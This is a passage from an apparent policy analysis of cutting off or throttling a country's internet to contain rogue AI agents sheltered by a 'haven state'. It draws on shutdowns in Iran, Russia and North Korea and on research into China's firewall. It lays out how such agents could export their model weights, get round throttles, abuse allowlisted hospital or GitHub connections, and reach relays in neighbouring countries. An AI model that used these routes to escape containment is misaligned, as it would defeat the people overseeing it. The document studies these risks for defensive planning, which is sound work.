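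The state also tried to stop people from sharing approved connections. Some Iranians received text messages from a sender called "POLICE", warning that repeated attempts to reach the international internet could lead to a blocked phone line and prosecution. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* tracks the crackdown on sharing through changes in the remaining traffic.

These arrangements outlasted the blackout. Some customers could still buy Pro Internet after May 26. UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026), citing Al Jazeera, reports that the authorities are considering giving researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs secure international access during future restrictions.

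Iran's First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref, a reformist, told clerics in Qom that the internet cuts had failed, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert*. He said that VPNs had destroyed the state's control of the internet and that the cuts had done the economy more harm than good. He chaired the committee that voted 9 to 2 on May 25 to restore access, so he was defending his own decision.

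### Russia rehearses

Iran can filter its traffic at two gateways. Russia has too many carriers with foreign connections for that, so its government has put filters inside the operators' networks. A law signed in May 2019 and in force from that November, often called the sovereign internet law, requires operators to install equipment supplied by the regulator, Roskomnadzor. The equipment, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"), inspects traffic and can slow or drop it. Roskomnadzor controls it remotely, so it can block traffic without the operator's help, and the operator may not know what the equipment is doing.

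The law also provides for a national domain name system and lets Roskomnadzor take over routing when it judges that the network is under threat. Supporters presented the law as a defense against foreigners who might disconnect Russia.

Roskomnadzor's first well-known use of the boxes was to slow Twitter in March 2021. The filter matched any domain containing "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening domain, so it also slowed other sites, including microsoft.com. Because the regulator controlled the boxes centrally, the badly written rule took effect on many networks at once.

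The government has also held exercises to see whether Russia's internet could operate without the rest of the world. After the first, in December 2019, the communications ministry said the exercise had succeeded and ordinary users had noticed nothing. In July 2021, the Russian newspaper RBC reported that all the large operators had taken part in a month of tests, which included physically disconnecting the Russian part of the internet. Officials also called an overnight exercise in July 2023 a success.

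These announcements are weak evidence because the officials were judging their own exercises and published few details. Outside monitors didn't record a nationwide disconnection in 2019 or 2021, as they would have if Russia had withdrawn its routes or stopped its foreign traffic for more than a short time. A brief test on part of the network, or in a laboratory, could have fit the official description without showing how banks and hospitals would cope with a real cut.

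The December 2024 test was easier to observe. People in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia, three mainly Muslim republics in the North Caucasus, lost access to foreign services such as Google, YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram for about a day, and many VPNs failed too. Roskomnadzor said it was checking whether the infrastructure could keep important services running. The test showed that the state could cut a region off from much of the foreign internet, but not that all of Russia could function for months without foreign connections.

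In May 2025, Russian regions began shutting down mobile internet frequently, often for hours or days at a time. Officials said that Ukrainian drones were using the mobile networks. Fixed lines usually stayed on. In September 2025, the digital ministry published a list of services that would stay available on phones during these shutdowns. It included the state services portal, Yandex, the social network VKontakte, online marketplaces and Max, a messaging app that the state promotes. The list resembles Iran's list of approved services, although Russia's began as a way to make local mobile shutdowns less disruptive.

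During its tests, Russia could switch its foreign links back on if something broke, which it couldn't do if outsiders cut the country off. But its engineers would know from the tests which domestic services depend on foreign servers, and could replace those servers beforehand.

### North Korea loses its connection

North Korea has very few connections to the global internet. In 2015, Aben's *The Internet in North Korea* reported 1,024 registered addresses in the whole country, all belonging to one network whose only visible provider was the Chinese carrier China Unicom.

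On the night of December 22–23, 2014, North Korea's internet went offline. The United States had just accused the country of hacking Sony Pictures over a comedy about its leader, and President Obama had promised a "proportionate response". Dyn Research, which monitored internet routing, measured an outage of 9 hours and 31 minutes (Biddle, 2014, *N.Korea's Internet collapses after Sony hack*). Cloudflare put it at 9 hours and 50 minutes.

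Neither Dyn nor Cloudflare could say why North Korea's connection had collapsed. It had been unstable over the preceding weekend, and Dyn thought the collapse looked like a fragile network under attack from outside, though power failures were also possible. Cloudflare's cofounder Matthew Prince suggested North Korea might have disconnected itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea back online* (2014), China could also have decided to end its access, since all four of North Korea's prefixes depended on China Unicom. That would be a rare example of one government isolating another country by ending its transit, but there is no evidence that China did this.

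Aben found signs that the public records didn't show every connection. During an outage in August 2015, after North Korea's prefixes had vanished from the routing data, between 20% and 35% of test queries to its name servers still received answers. Some networks may have had private routes that they did not pass on, or fake servers may have sent the answers. The satellite operator Intelsat had previously provided North Korea with backup links. Aben also identified a block of addresses assigned to China but registered in the name of North Korea's postal and telecom company. It went down at about the same time as the official North Korean prefixes in one outage but not in another, so he couldn't tell whether they shared a connection.

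In January 2022, attackers knocked North Korea's servers offline with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. One attack left North Korean websites largely unreachable from 6 a.m. to noon the day after a missile test, according to NK News' *DDOS attack cuts off North Korea’s internet after fifth missile test*. Some suspected Western governments, but an independent hacker using the name P4x then claimed sole credit, according to *A US Hacker Blasted North Korea off the Internet Following Missile Tests* (Cluley, 2022). North Korean spies had hacked him a year earlier. If his account is right, one person abroad could interrupt a whole country's connection without any carrier's help, at least when the country had as few servers as North Korea.

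In June 2025, North Korea's internet connections through China and Russia both failed for several hours. Researchers quoted in The Star's *Experts* (2025) thought this pointed to an internal fault, since an outside event would have had to affect both links.

The longest of these disruptions began at about 11 a.m. local time on October 20, 2026, and continued on and off for 32 hours. More than 40 official websites failed, including those of the foreign ministry and the state news agency KCNA. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s websites go dark as Kim Jong-un death rumor fuels speculation* reports that KCNA was inaccessible for about 19 of the first 24 hours.

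Kentik attributed the outages to a DDoS attack. Madory told Reuters that waves of traffic from places such as Vietnam and Venezuela had started at the same moment (*North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says*, The Straits Times). He could see only part of the traffic aimed at North Korea and didn't know who had sent it. Before he published this finding, the head of a South Korean security company had suggested that an unstable power supply was shutting down routers. Both explanations could be true, but a power failure in Pyongyang wouldn't easily explain a sudden wave of traffic from several countries.

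Another monitoring service, Telecom Observer, detected nearly six hours of routing disruption starting at 18:10 GMT that day, according to *North Korean websites hit by intermittent outages, analysts say* (2026). The disruption began about 16 hours after the first websites failed, so it can't explain how the outage started.

DDoS attacks are a poor substitute for ending a country's transit. The attacker has to keep sending traffic, and the target comes back online when the attack stops. The attack also congests the networks that carry its traffic. Bringing down a country that hosts large data centers would take far more traffic than bringing down North Korea, which had a handful of servers behind a few links. Operators in such a country could also filter out some of the traffic before it reached them.

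### Who controls the gateway

Iran's Supreme National Security Council sent its order for the January blackout to TIC, a state company. The council could also replace people who disagreed with the method. The chief executive of the mobile operator Irancell lost his job after the cut, and his successor had ties to the defense ministry. Public reports said the former chief executive had resisted the cut, while people in the industry told Filterwatch that the dispute was over how to carry it out. Even with this much authority over the carriers, Iran needed more than two hours to stop its traffic.

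A coalition would have no such authority over the haven state's carriers, which would try to get around the cut, and none of these shutdowns had to withstand carriers doing that.

Allowlisting is also harder from outside. Iran's filters can identify the subscriber using a connection because the mobile operator knows whose SIM card it is. A coalition's filters could identify only an address, so if the coalition exempted a hospital, the haven state's carrier could send other traffic through the hospital's address. Iran's own allowlist may already work in a similar way. From January 13, Madory saw traffic to TIC's own network rise and fall with the time of day, although few users normally connect there directly. He thinks TIC was probably forwarding traffic for approved users, in which case it would have appeared to foreign networks to come from TIC's addresses, not the users'.

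A haven state could hide the agents' traffic in the same way. It would give the data center the equivalent of a white SIM card, so that the agents got first use of any foreign capacity that survived the isolation.

Preparation also affects how long a country can hold out. In January, Iran shut down its domestic network along with its foreign connections, and it began restoring services after a week as losses mounted. From February, it left the domestic network running and sustained the foreign cutoff for 88 days. The domestic network let people pay bills and order food without foreign connections, though the war probably also helped prolong the cutoff by making the government more willing to accept losses. A similar network would help a haven state wait for a coalition to lose patience.

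## How much gets through a national firewall?

Iran's filters stopped almost all foreign traffic during the cuts of 2026, but censors usually aim to block much less. A national firewall, such as China's, lets most traffic cross the border and tries to stop only what the government has banned. Researchers have measured how often it misses banned traffic. Their results matter for isolation because a coalition that exempted hospitals and banks would also have to tell unwanted traffic from the traffic it meant to allow.

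### How a firewall chooses what to block

Most visits to a website reveal its name more than once, and a firewall can act on the name each time. When someone in Iran looks up a banned site, the filters intercept the DNS query and return a false address. Aceto and colleagues explain that this address is inside the domestic network and leads to a page announcing the block.

A browser that already has the right address still has to send the server the site's name. On an unencrypted connection, Iran's filters read the name in the request and return an error. On an encrypted connection, the browser's opening message usually contains the name in readable form. The filters read it and send a forged command to close the connection.

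QUIC, a newer protocol that carries about 30% of Cloudflare's traffic, encrypts the opening message too, but with a key that anyone watching the connection can calculate. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) found that China's firewall has been decrypting these messages since April 2024. Decryption takes computing power, and the blocking became less effective even under moderate traffic.

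Circumvention tools hide the site's name completely by sending encrypted traffic through a relay server abroad. The firewall can detect only a connection to an unfamiliar address, so its operators have to guess whether the server there is a relay.

A firewall can guess what to block from the kind of traffic. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out China's method by sending test data between servers in China and the United States. From November 2021, the firewall examined the first data packet on a connection. Encrypted data looks random, so about half of its bits are ones. The firewall let a connection through if the share of ones was below 42.5% or above 57.5%, if the packet contained enough printable characters, or if it began like an ordinary web connection. It could block anything else. These crude rules caught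 several popular relay protocols at once.

A firewall can also contact the suspected server and see how it responds. By 2012, China was doing this to find relays for Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers that hides who is talking to whom. Developers then made their servers respond in ways that didn't reveal their purpose. Users of Shadowsocks, a relay protocol popular in China, had little trouble from September 2020 until the new filter appeared in November 2021. In more than 99% of Wu and colleagues' tests, that filter blocked the connection without contacting the server first.

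### What gets past China's firewall

To see how widely China applied the 2021 rules, Wu and colleagues sent random data from Beijing to addresses around the world. Of the 5.5 million addresses that gave a clear result, 98% were unaffected. The rest belonged mostly to companies that rent out servers, which are a natural place to put a relay. The firewall blocked only about 26% of connections to those addresses, apparently at random. After blocking a connection, it usually dropped all traffic from the same computer to the same port on that server for two or three minutes.

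At that rate, the chance that ten connections in a row get through is about 5%. Loading a single web page can take dozens of connections, so a person trying to browse would soon have given up. A program that needed only one connection would have succeeded on its first attempt about three times in four, and if it failed, it could have tried again a few minutes later.

The researchers suspect that the firewall held back partly to avoid blocking ordinary traffic by mistake. They tested the rules on all connections on an American university's network, where they expected few relays. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of the connections. In a country of China's size, a similar error rate would interrupt many businesses.

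The filter also acted only when a computer in China opened the connection and sent the random data. It ignored the same data on connections opened from the United States. A coalition would have to filter connections opened from either side, since a machine abroad could open one to an agent in the haven state.

Developers began changing their tools in January 2022, about two months after the filter appeared, and the changes were reportedly still working in February 2023. According to Wu's slides for a later talk, this kind of blocking stopped in March 2023. The percentages therefore describe a past system, but the trade-off between missing relays and disrupting ordinary traffic remains.

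Many Chinese users now pay for commercial relay services they call "airports". Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed 1,667 people who regularly evade the firewall. Of these, 55% used airports, the most popular ready-made tool, and the same share ran their own relay.

The researchers bought subscriptions to 35 "airports", paid services for getting around the firewall. For a week in April 2025, they downloaded a file from abroad every hour, using rented servers in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai. The median speed was 131.6 megabits per second through an airport and 64.2 on a direct connection. In the slowest hour of the day, the speed was 71.7 megabits per second through airports and 7.3 on the direct connection. People who paid to evade the firewall could reach even uncensored foreign sites faster than people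 who didn't.

Airports are probably fast because of how they carry traffic across the border. Subscribers usually connect to a server inside China, where 92% of the entry servers were, and the airport carries their traffic abroad. Operators say they lease private international lines, which avoid the firewall and its congestion. Habib and colleagues couldn't confirm this, though the speeds are consistent with it. One survey respondent reported paying several thousand dollars a month to lease fiber between China and Hong Kong. For subscribers, the median price was $16 per terabyte, and people who used only airports typically spent $2.80 a month.

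These results somewhat overstate how well the airports perform, because the researchers tested only the servers that responded fastest. About 15% of the measurements were below 1 megabit per second, mostly from four bad airports. The government also takes airports down frequently, and many operators censor some content themselves. Of the 15 the researchers checked, 12 blocked sites of the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

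Better-known tools did worse. The researchers tried eight from Beijing, and only three worked. The five that failed were three large commercial VPNs, Tor's Android app and Psiphon, a free tool that switches between several ways of disguising traffic.

The firewall has also filtered inconsistently within China. In *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014), Ensafi, Winter and colleagues found failures across the country with no obvious geographical pattern. One block of addresses seemed to have unfiltered access to parts of the Tor network.

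In August 2023, the province of Henan, home to about 99 million people, began running a second firewall on traffic leaving the province. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues found in *A Wall Behind A Wall* that it sometimes blocked ten times as many websites as the national firewall. Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025) reports that in one experiment, from December 2023 to March 2025, Henan's firewall blocked 4.2 million domains and the national firewall blocked 741,542. Although Henan's firewall blocked more sites, its equipment was less sophisticated, and the researchers found simple ways around it.

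### What gets past Iran's filters

Anonymous, Niere and colleagues were already testing Iran's censorship when the government cut the country off in June 2025 (*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*). They sent requests naming 9,000 popular domains from a rented server in Iran to their own server in Germany, and counted a domain as censored if more than half of the attempts failed. The table gives the share of domains censored for each type of request. DNS queries can travel over TCP, a protocol that confirms delivery, or over UDP, which doesn't.

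| Type of request | Before June 13 | Just before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS over UDP | 15.1% | 16.8% | 89.2% |
| DNS over TCP | 15.1% | 96.7% | 15.4% |
| Unencrypted web | 15.3% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Encrypted web | 15.0% | 17.3% | 15.2% |
| QUIC | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In normal times, the filters let through about 85% of these popular names. As the cut approached, the censors blocked whole protocols instead of particular names. The 89.2% failure rate is misleading because those failures came from an unstable network that was losing packets, not from censorship of particular sites. The test used only one Iranian server, and other networks may have had different filters.

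The server itself was unreachable from June 18 to 25, but the code-sharing site GitHub stayed available through an approved address, and Iranians used it to share information about the shutdown and ways around it. Aceto and colleagues say that several methods together let millions of people keep partial access that month.

The January 2026 cut was much stricter. Aceto and colleagues found that no circumvention tool that depends on an ordinary internet connection could get past the allowlist, even by disguising its traffic. Arab News' *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (2026) likewise notes that VPNs cannot create a connection where none exists.

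Two kinds of tool kept working because they didn't use Iran's networks. The first was Starlink. Activists had helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into the country, and Filterwatch reports that terminals there connected thousands of people during the cut. Jamming destroyed up to 80% of packets in some areas and hardly affected others. The second was apps that pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. Iranians downloaded one of these, Noghteha, more than 72,000 times between January 8 and 10. It helped people inside the country reach one another, but messages can't cross the border this way unless someone near it relays them. Security researchers had also found serious flaws in Bitchat, the app on which Noghteha was based.

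Most VPNs failed, but users told Filterwatch that some proxy services had minor success. Aceto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run censorship tests during the cut, so a few leaks could have gone unmeasured. After the cut, Tor appeared unfiltered in tests by OONI, a project that collects censorship measurements from volunteers, while Psiphon stayed blocked.

People may still use a tool that fails a test. Aceto and colleagues list Psiphon as blocked before the January cut, yet Arab News reports that millions of people turned to it before the war began on February 28. Psiphon can switch methods, which could explain the difference, since one method may fail a test while another still works.

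The evidence from Russia is less precise. Many VPNs failed during the December 2024 test in the North Caucasus, so the state's filters can recognize common tools. Those failures are little help in estimating how much a determined user could have sent with a less common one.

### People and capacity

The share of people who get past a firewall can be very different from the share of traffic that does. If a country's ten million internet users exchange 1,000 gigabits per second with the outside world at busy times, a filter that stops 99% of that traffic leaves 10 gigabits per second. Split equally, that gives each person 1 kilobit per second, far too little to load a modern web page. If only a thousand people share it, each gets 10 megabits per second, enough for high-definition video. Traffic monitors would show the same 99% drop in both cases.

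Iran's cuts resembled the second case. NetBlocks' research chief, Isik Mater, told Arab News in March that about 1% of typical connectivity was "still a large figure in absolute terms". In January, traffic fell below 1% of normal, while about 3% of the addresses researchers tested from abroad still responded. Those responses may have been measurement errors or come from approved users.

The Chinese survey can't show how many people evade the firewall, because the researchers recruited respondents through websites and channels devoted to evading it. At the median download speed in the speed tests, one paying user could send a terabyte in about 17 hours, if uploads are just as fast.

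Bad connections also reduce human traffic more than automated traffic. Aceto and colleagues found that during Iran's local disruptions before the January 2026 cut, web traffic that Cloudflare classifies as human fell to about 35% of its peak by January 4, while the share from automated programs rose. They think unreliable connections drove people away without affecting programs much, though a public holiday on January 2 may explain part of the drop. Like other programs, an AI agent could keep retrying a page long after a person would give up, and the agents in a haven state might need only a small fraction of the country's network capacity.

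### Would isolation leak less than censorship?

On the links it controls, a coalition could block much more than China's firewall does. China has to tell relays apart from ordinary business traffic, and its caution about blocking that traffic lets some relays through. A coalition that wanted to stop everything could discard every packet to or from the haven state's addresses without examining any of them. An error rate of 0.6% wouldn't deter it, because it would mean to block all the traffic anyway. Iran's January cut is a closer comparison, and it defeated nearly every tool that relied on the country's own networks.

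Iran also had to weigh the damage to itself. Filterwatch cites an estimate of losses of 5 trillion tomans per day. A coalition would bear little of the haven state's losses, so it could keep the country cut off for longer.

It would also have power over the other end of the connection. The airports' exit servers were most often in Hong Kong, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. The US government can order an American hosting company to shut down a relay, which the Chinese government can't do.

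The haven state's help is the strongest reason to expect isolation to leak more than China's firewall does. Airport operators in China work against their government. Some disguise their income, and one payment page was labeled as a liquor and tobacco store's. If their accounts are right, they still manage to lease private lines across the border. A haven state could lease such lines openly through its national carrier, and its police could protect the people running them instead of arresting them.

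Filtering is harder when there are more places to do it, too. Ivanović and colleagues consider strict enforcement at all of one country's border networks difficult, even for that country's own censors. A coalition would also have to coordinate several governments, and any traffic could cross a link it missed without being disguised.

Exemptions would create smaller gaps. In June 2025, GitHub's address was approved, so Iranians could post messages there as well as code. Agents inside the haven state could exchange instructions with machines outside it through any exempted service where users can post.

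Relays in third countries would be harder to deal with. China's firewall sits between the user and the relay, so it can examine the encrypted traffic and test the server. If the agents' traffic crossed into a friendly neighbor and went through a relay there, the coalition's filters would be on the far side of the relay, where a login to a foreign bank would look like any other customer's login from the neighboring country. The coalition could block the neighbor's addresses, but that would cut off people who had nothing to do with the agents. If it tried to identify the relays instead, it would have to guess, as China's censors do, but with less evidence.

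## Could throttling or selective filtering replace a complete cut?

A coalition that doesn't want to disconnect a whole population could leave the haven state's links open and limit what passes through them. It could cap total traffic, slow down particular services, or block only data center addresses. It could also impose an allowlist, as Iran did at home, and block everything except approved users such as hospitals and banks.

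Like a full cut, throttling and selective filtering fail if one foreign provider refuses to take part and carries the agents' traffic at full speed. But they might be easier to agree on, since a neighbor that would never help disconnect a country's hospitals might agree to filter traffic to and from that country's data centers.

### How throttling works

Throttling deliberately slows traffic without blocking it. An operator sets a maximum rate, and a router or filtering box measures the data passing through. When traffic exceeds that rate, the equipment can hold the extra packets and send them later (shaping) or drop them (policing). If packets are dropped, the sending computer detects the loss, resends them and slows down.

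A provider can use one setting on a customer's port to throttle everything the customer sends. Throttling one service is harder because the equipment has to recognize it. Russia's filtering boxes slowed Twitter in March 2021 on all mobile networks and half of landline services. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, worked out how the boxes did this. They recorded a computer downloading a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter on an unthrottled line, then replayed the exchange between Russian connections and a server at their American university, without contacting Twitter. On the throttled lines, the replay slowed to 130 to 150 kilobits per second, a speed at which the image takes more than 20 seconds to load. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers flipped every bit in the recording, which left the boxes nothing to recognize.

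Russia's throttling devices slowed a connection if its opening message contained Twitter's name. They failed to detect the name if the sender split that message across several packets, and they stopped inspecting a connection if it began with more than 100 random bytes. They also did not throttle connections opened from outside Russia, and VPNs and encrypted proxies got past them. Xue and colleagues thought that only expert users would manage most of these workarounds, but an AI agent could build them into every connection it opened.

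The slowdown helped Russia get what it wanted from Twitter, which removed 91% of the posts the government had complained about. Roskomnadzor was also threatening to block the site completely, so throttling may not have been the only cause. Twitter wanted to keep its Russian users, but rogue agents would have no similar reason to comply.

Throttling one service can also disrupt others. On the first day that Russia throttled Twitter, traffic to the state carrier Rostelecom fell by as much as 24%, according to Madory's figures in Techdirt's *Russia Ramps Up Censorship Beef With Twitter Using Deep Packet Inspection Tech* (2021). Government websites also went offline that day. Officials blamed a fault at Rostelecom, while commentators quoted by Global Voices (2021) suspected the throttling was the cause.

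A coalition would be worse placed in the network than Roskomnadzor was. The Russian boxes were within five network hops of the users. Roskomnadzor had advised operators to install them ahead of the equipment that lets many customers share one public address, presumably so that the boxes could tell customers apart. A coalition's equipment would be across the border, where thousands of customers may appear as a single address, so it couldn't slow one of them without slowing the rest.

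### How to detect throttling

A connection may be slow because of congestion rather than deliberate throttling, so researchers look for signs that distinguish the two. As bassosimone explains in *OONI throttling experiment*, throttling tends to hold connections at a predictable speed, such as 128 kilobits per second, while speeds on a congested line vary and often follow the time of day. OONI looks for slowdowns that are at least tenfold. It compares many volunteers' tests with earlier ones from the same network, because a single slow test proves little.

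Delay is another clue to whether a slow connection is being throttled, because packets on a congested line wait in queues and round trips take longer. Anderson (2013), in *Dimming the Internet*, studied speed tests that Iranians ran, many of them through a file-sharing program. Median download speed fell by 77% from November 30, 2011 to August 15, 2012, and by 69% from October 4 to November 22, 2012. Round-trip times did not rise to match, so heavy use probably wasn't the cause. Both periods coincided with other interference, such as jammed broadcasts or blocked websites.

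In the first two months, every network with enough tests lost more than 74% of its speed. By August to October 2012, Sharif University of Technology had recovered to within about 2% of its earlier speed, while the state carrier TIC was still about 90% below. Anderson expected banks and ministries to get exemptions too, since these are trivial to set up on ordinary network equipment.

A coalition could run similar tests to check whether its members were applying an agreed limit, since some might not. Former staff of Iranian providers claimed that small companies delayed carrying out throttling orders for fear of losing customers, though Anderson treats this as an untested story.

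### Cutting connections off after 16 kilobytes

In June 2025, Russian providers began using a different kind of limit. Tremante and Starzak report in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* that users in Russia could load only the first 16 kilobytes of anything on a site protected by Cloudflare, which delivers a large number of websites. That is 10 to 14 packets, too little for most pages. Cloudflare found heavy packet loss at its Russian data centers and a jump in connections that broke off just after data started to flow. Either alone could have had another cause, but together they matched reports from people in Russia.

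The limit reportedly also affected the hosting companies Hetzner, DigitalOcean and OVH, so it is close to a precedent for filtering by type of provider. The Russian news site Mediazona suggested in *The 16‑kilobyte curtain* (2025) that the aim was to push people toward Russian services. It also warned that the limit left Russian businesses exposed to DDoS attacks, since many sites rely on Cloudflare for protection.

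A limit of 16 kilobytes per connection would be little more than a nuisance to agents. An agent exchanging 400 bytes of text per second would reach the limit in 40 seconds and then have to reconnect. Sending a terabyte would take 62.5 million connections. If each lasted half a second and the agent kept 100 open at once, the transfer would take less than four days, plus some time for the data needed to set up each connection. Limiting each address's total traffic would work better, as long as the agent couldn't get more addresses.

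### What a capacity cap would stop

Agents in a haven state might want to send two very different things abroad. One is their model weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with this file and suitable computers can run the model, so agents that export their weights may survive even if the haven state later shuts them down. The other is ordinary messages, such as commands to a bank's server.

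Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Suppose also that the agents have the whole link to themselves and that the transfer never fails. If $S$ is the size of the file in bytes and $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, the transfer takes

$$T = \frac{8S}{C}$$

seconds. At 10 megabits per second, this is 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

An agent exchanging 400 bytes of text per second, or roughly 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), needs 3.2 kilobits per second. A 10-megabit link can carry the traffic of about 3,000 such agents at once, or somewhat fewer after counting the addressing information on each packet.

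| Capacity available to the agents | Time to export one terabyte | Agents exchanging text at once |
|---|---|---|
| 130 kilobits per second (Russia's limit on Twitter) | Almost two years | About 40 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 300 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About 3,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | Just over 2 hours | About 300,000 |

A cap therefore hampers the export of weights far more than the agents' messages. Both figures depend on the assumptions, though. Storing the weights less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, and exporting it at 10 megabits per second would then take just over two days. An agent that loads a two-megabyte web page every minute needs about 267 kilobits per second, so the same link could carry only 37 such agents. Agents could get around this by not loading the images.

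A cap would also limit the theft of large databases and floods of junk traffic sent directly from the haven state. But agents that had already taken over machines abroad could use a command of only a few bytes to make those machines send the flood. McColo's customers controlled their botnets this way.

A cap low enough to delay the export of weights would be almost as hard on residents as a full cut. A cap of 10 megabits per second, for example, would leave each of ten million internet users with one bit per second. A cap that residents could live with would barely affect the agents. If the country normally exchanged 1,000 gigabits per second with the outside world and the coalition left it a tenth of that, the government could reserve 1% of the remaining 100 gigabits for the agents. That would give them one gigabit per second, enough to export their weights in an afternoon.

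Throttling each address instead of the whole country doesn't prevent large data transfers. A thousand addresses limited to 130 kilobits per second each can together move a terabyte in about 17 hours, and most countries have far more than a thousand addresses.

### Blocking only data centers

The computers that run large AI models are mostly in data centers, while residents connect from homes, offices and phones. A coalition could block only the data centers' IP prefixes. Residents of the haven state could still use foreign websites, but nobody abroad could reach websites hosted in its data centers.

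An accurate list of prefixes would be hard to compile, because address databases put some machines in the wrong country. During Iran's 2026 shutdowns, some addresses that databases placed in Iran remained reachable, including some belonging to ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers other organizations' websites. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that traffic to these addresses went through foreign networks and never passed Iran's gateway. Some of the machines may not have been in Iran.

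The haven state could also make the list useless. Its national carrier could send the data centers' traffic through the equipment that lets home customers share internet addresses, making it look like household traffic. The coalition would then have to block the shared addresses too, which would disconnect most of the population.

How well filtering works therefore depends heavily on why the state is a haven. A government that shelters the agents would help them evade the filter. One that wants to stop them but can't, perhaps because it has lost control of part of its territory, would have good reason to help the coalition keep the list up to date. Blocking data centers could work quite well in that case, unless the agents could rent or steal home connections without the government's help.

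### Allowing only hospitals and banks

An allowlist blocks every address the coalition hasn't approved, including any the haven state acquires later, so the coalition doesn't need to find the agents' addresses. But the haven state could route the agents' traffic through an approved hospital's connection.

The coalition could limit the damage by approving pairs of addresses. A hospital could then reach only its drug supplier and a medical database, and an agent using the hospital's connection would face the same limit. This is much stricter than exempting the hospital outright, but few organizations could manage with so little access. Aid workers need email, shared files and video calls. Hospital software may run on a large cloud company's servers, at addresses shared with thousands of other customers. Any approved email or file-storage service would give the agents a path out, as GitHub gave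 Iranians in June 2025.

Blocking payments could stop a country from importing food and medicine, but if payments were exempt from the filtering, AI agents with access to money could rent servers abroad or pay people to act for them.

Iran's exceptions to its internet restrictions leaked. In the first days of the war in 2026, the mobile operator MCI began selling unfiltered access through dialing codes that reportedly worked even during nationwide blackouts. According to Filterwatch, VPN developers and network researchers had found the codes by watching which parts of the network still worked, and shared them. AI agents could search for such gaps continuously. The foreign platforms Iran had approved also suffered intermittent disruptions, so its allowlist was unreliable even for the people it was supposed to serve.

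Companies that run approved services could close some of the gaps. An email provider in a coalition country could refuse large attachments from the haven state and limit how many messages each account sends. These limits would make it slow to export model weights by email, but they wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a short instruction to an accomplice.

### Comparing the options

The table assumes that every foreign network connected to the haven state cooperates.

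| Option | Effect on agents | Effect on residents | Difficulty of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 megabits per second for the whole country | Delays export of weights by days or weeks, but messages get through | Almost as bad as a full cut | Simple settings, but providers have to divide the cap among themselves |
| Cap at a tenth of normal capacity | Very small | Slow service, especially at busy times | Same as above |
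| Slowing particular services | Small, because VPNs evade it | Moderate, with some unrelated sites slowed by mistake | High, because equipment has to recognize each service |
| Blocking data-center addresses | Large if the government doesn't shelter the agents, small if it does | Fairly small, mostly the loss of foreign access to local websites | High, because the list needs constant updating |
| Allowlist | Large, but approved services leak | Severe for everyone not on the list | High, because the coalition has to vet users and the services they reach |
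| Full cut | Largest | Most severe | Simplest rules, with no exceptions to police |

The coalition could also combine an allowlist with a speed cap on each approved connection. If it approved 20 hospitals and aid offices at 1 megabit per second each, a government that took over all 20 lines could export a terabyte in less than five days, if at least one approved service accepted large files. At 100 kilobits per second each, the export would take 46 days. Hospitals could still send text and prescriptions at that speed, but a 100-megabyte medical scan would take more than two hours.

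Even at the lower rate, the 20 lines could carry the text traffic of about 600 agents. The combination would therefore suit a coalition mainly worried that the weights might leave the country. If the agents already had a copy abroad, the coalition would gain very little from the delay.

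## How can outsiders tell whether a country is really offline?

A coalition that had cut or capped a haven state's connections would need to check whether the measure was working, without help from the state's carriers. Several organizations already monitor countries' connections from outside, mostly to catch governments that shut down their own internet. Georgia Tech's IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis) combines routing records, test packets and stray traffic. Kentik and Cloudflare measure traffic, and OONI collects tests from volunteers inside a country. NetBlocks, based in Britain, combines its own measurements with other organizations' data and posts updates on social media.

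Aceto and colleagues found that only a few of these organizations collect first-hand data, so when several monitors agree, they may all be relying on the same measurement. Most are American and depend on US government or private funding. A haven state could use that to dispute their findings if the United States led the coalition.

### Routing records

RIPE NCC and the University of Oregon run collectors, routers that receive BGP announcements from networks around the world and publish them. IODA compares the latest records every five minutes. When a country withdraws its routes, as Egypt did in 2011, the change is visible almost immediately.

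Routing records show which routes networks have announced, but not whether packets get through. About 98% of Iran's usual IPv4 space stayed visible during the January 2026 cut, but IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* reports that the response to its test packets was only about 3%. Routing data did not reveal the June 2025 cut either. According to Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), the 3% to 10% of international traffic that remained then was probably for essential state services.

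Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared Iran's cuts since 2019 using the same method. In November 2019, the share of Iran's allocated address blocks with a visible route fell from 85.1% to 54.7%. In their 2022 and 2026 snapshots, the share stayed between 80% and 88%. These shares are lower than IODA's 98% because the total includes blocks that Iran never announces abroad.

Routing records might be more useful during an isolation, since a coalition would remove routes instead of filtering traffic behind them. But collectors receive routes only from networks that choose to connect to them. If Dune, the transit provider that stayed with the haven state in the earlier example, didn't send its routes to a collector and every other network refused them, the country would disappear from the public records even though Dune's customers could still reach it.

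### Test packets

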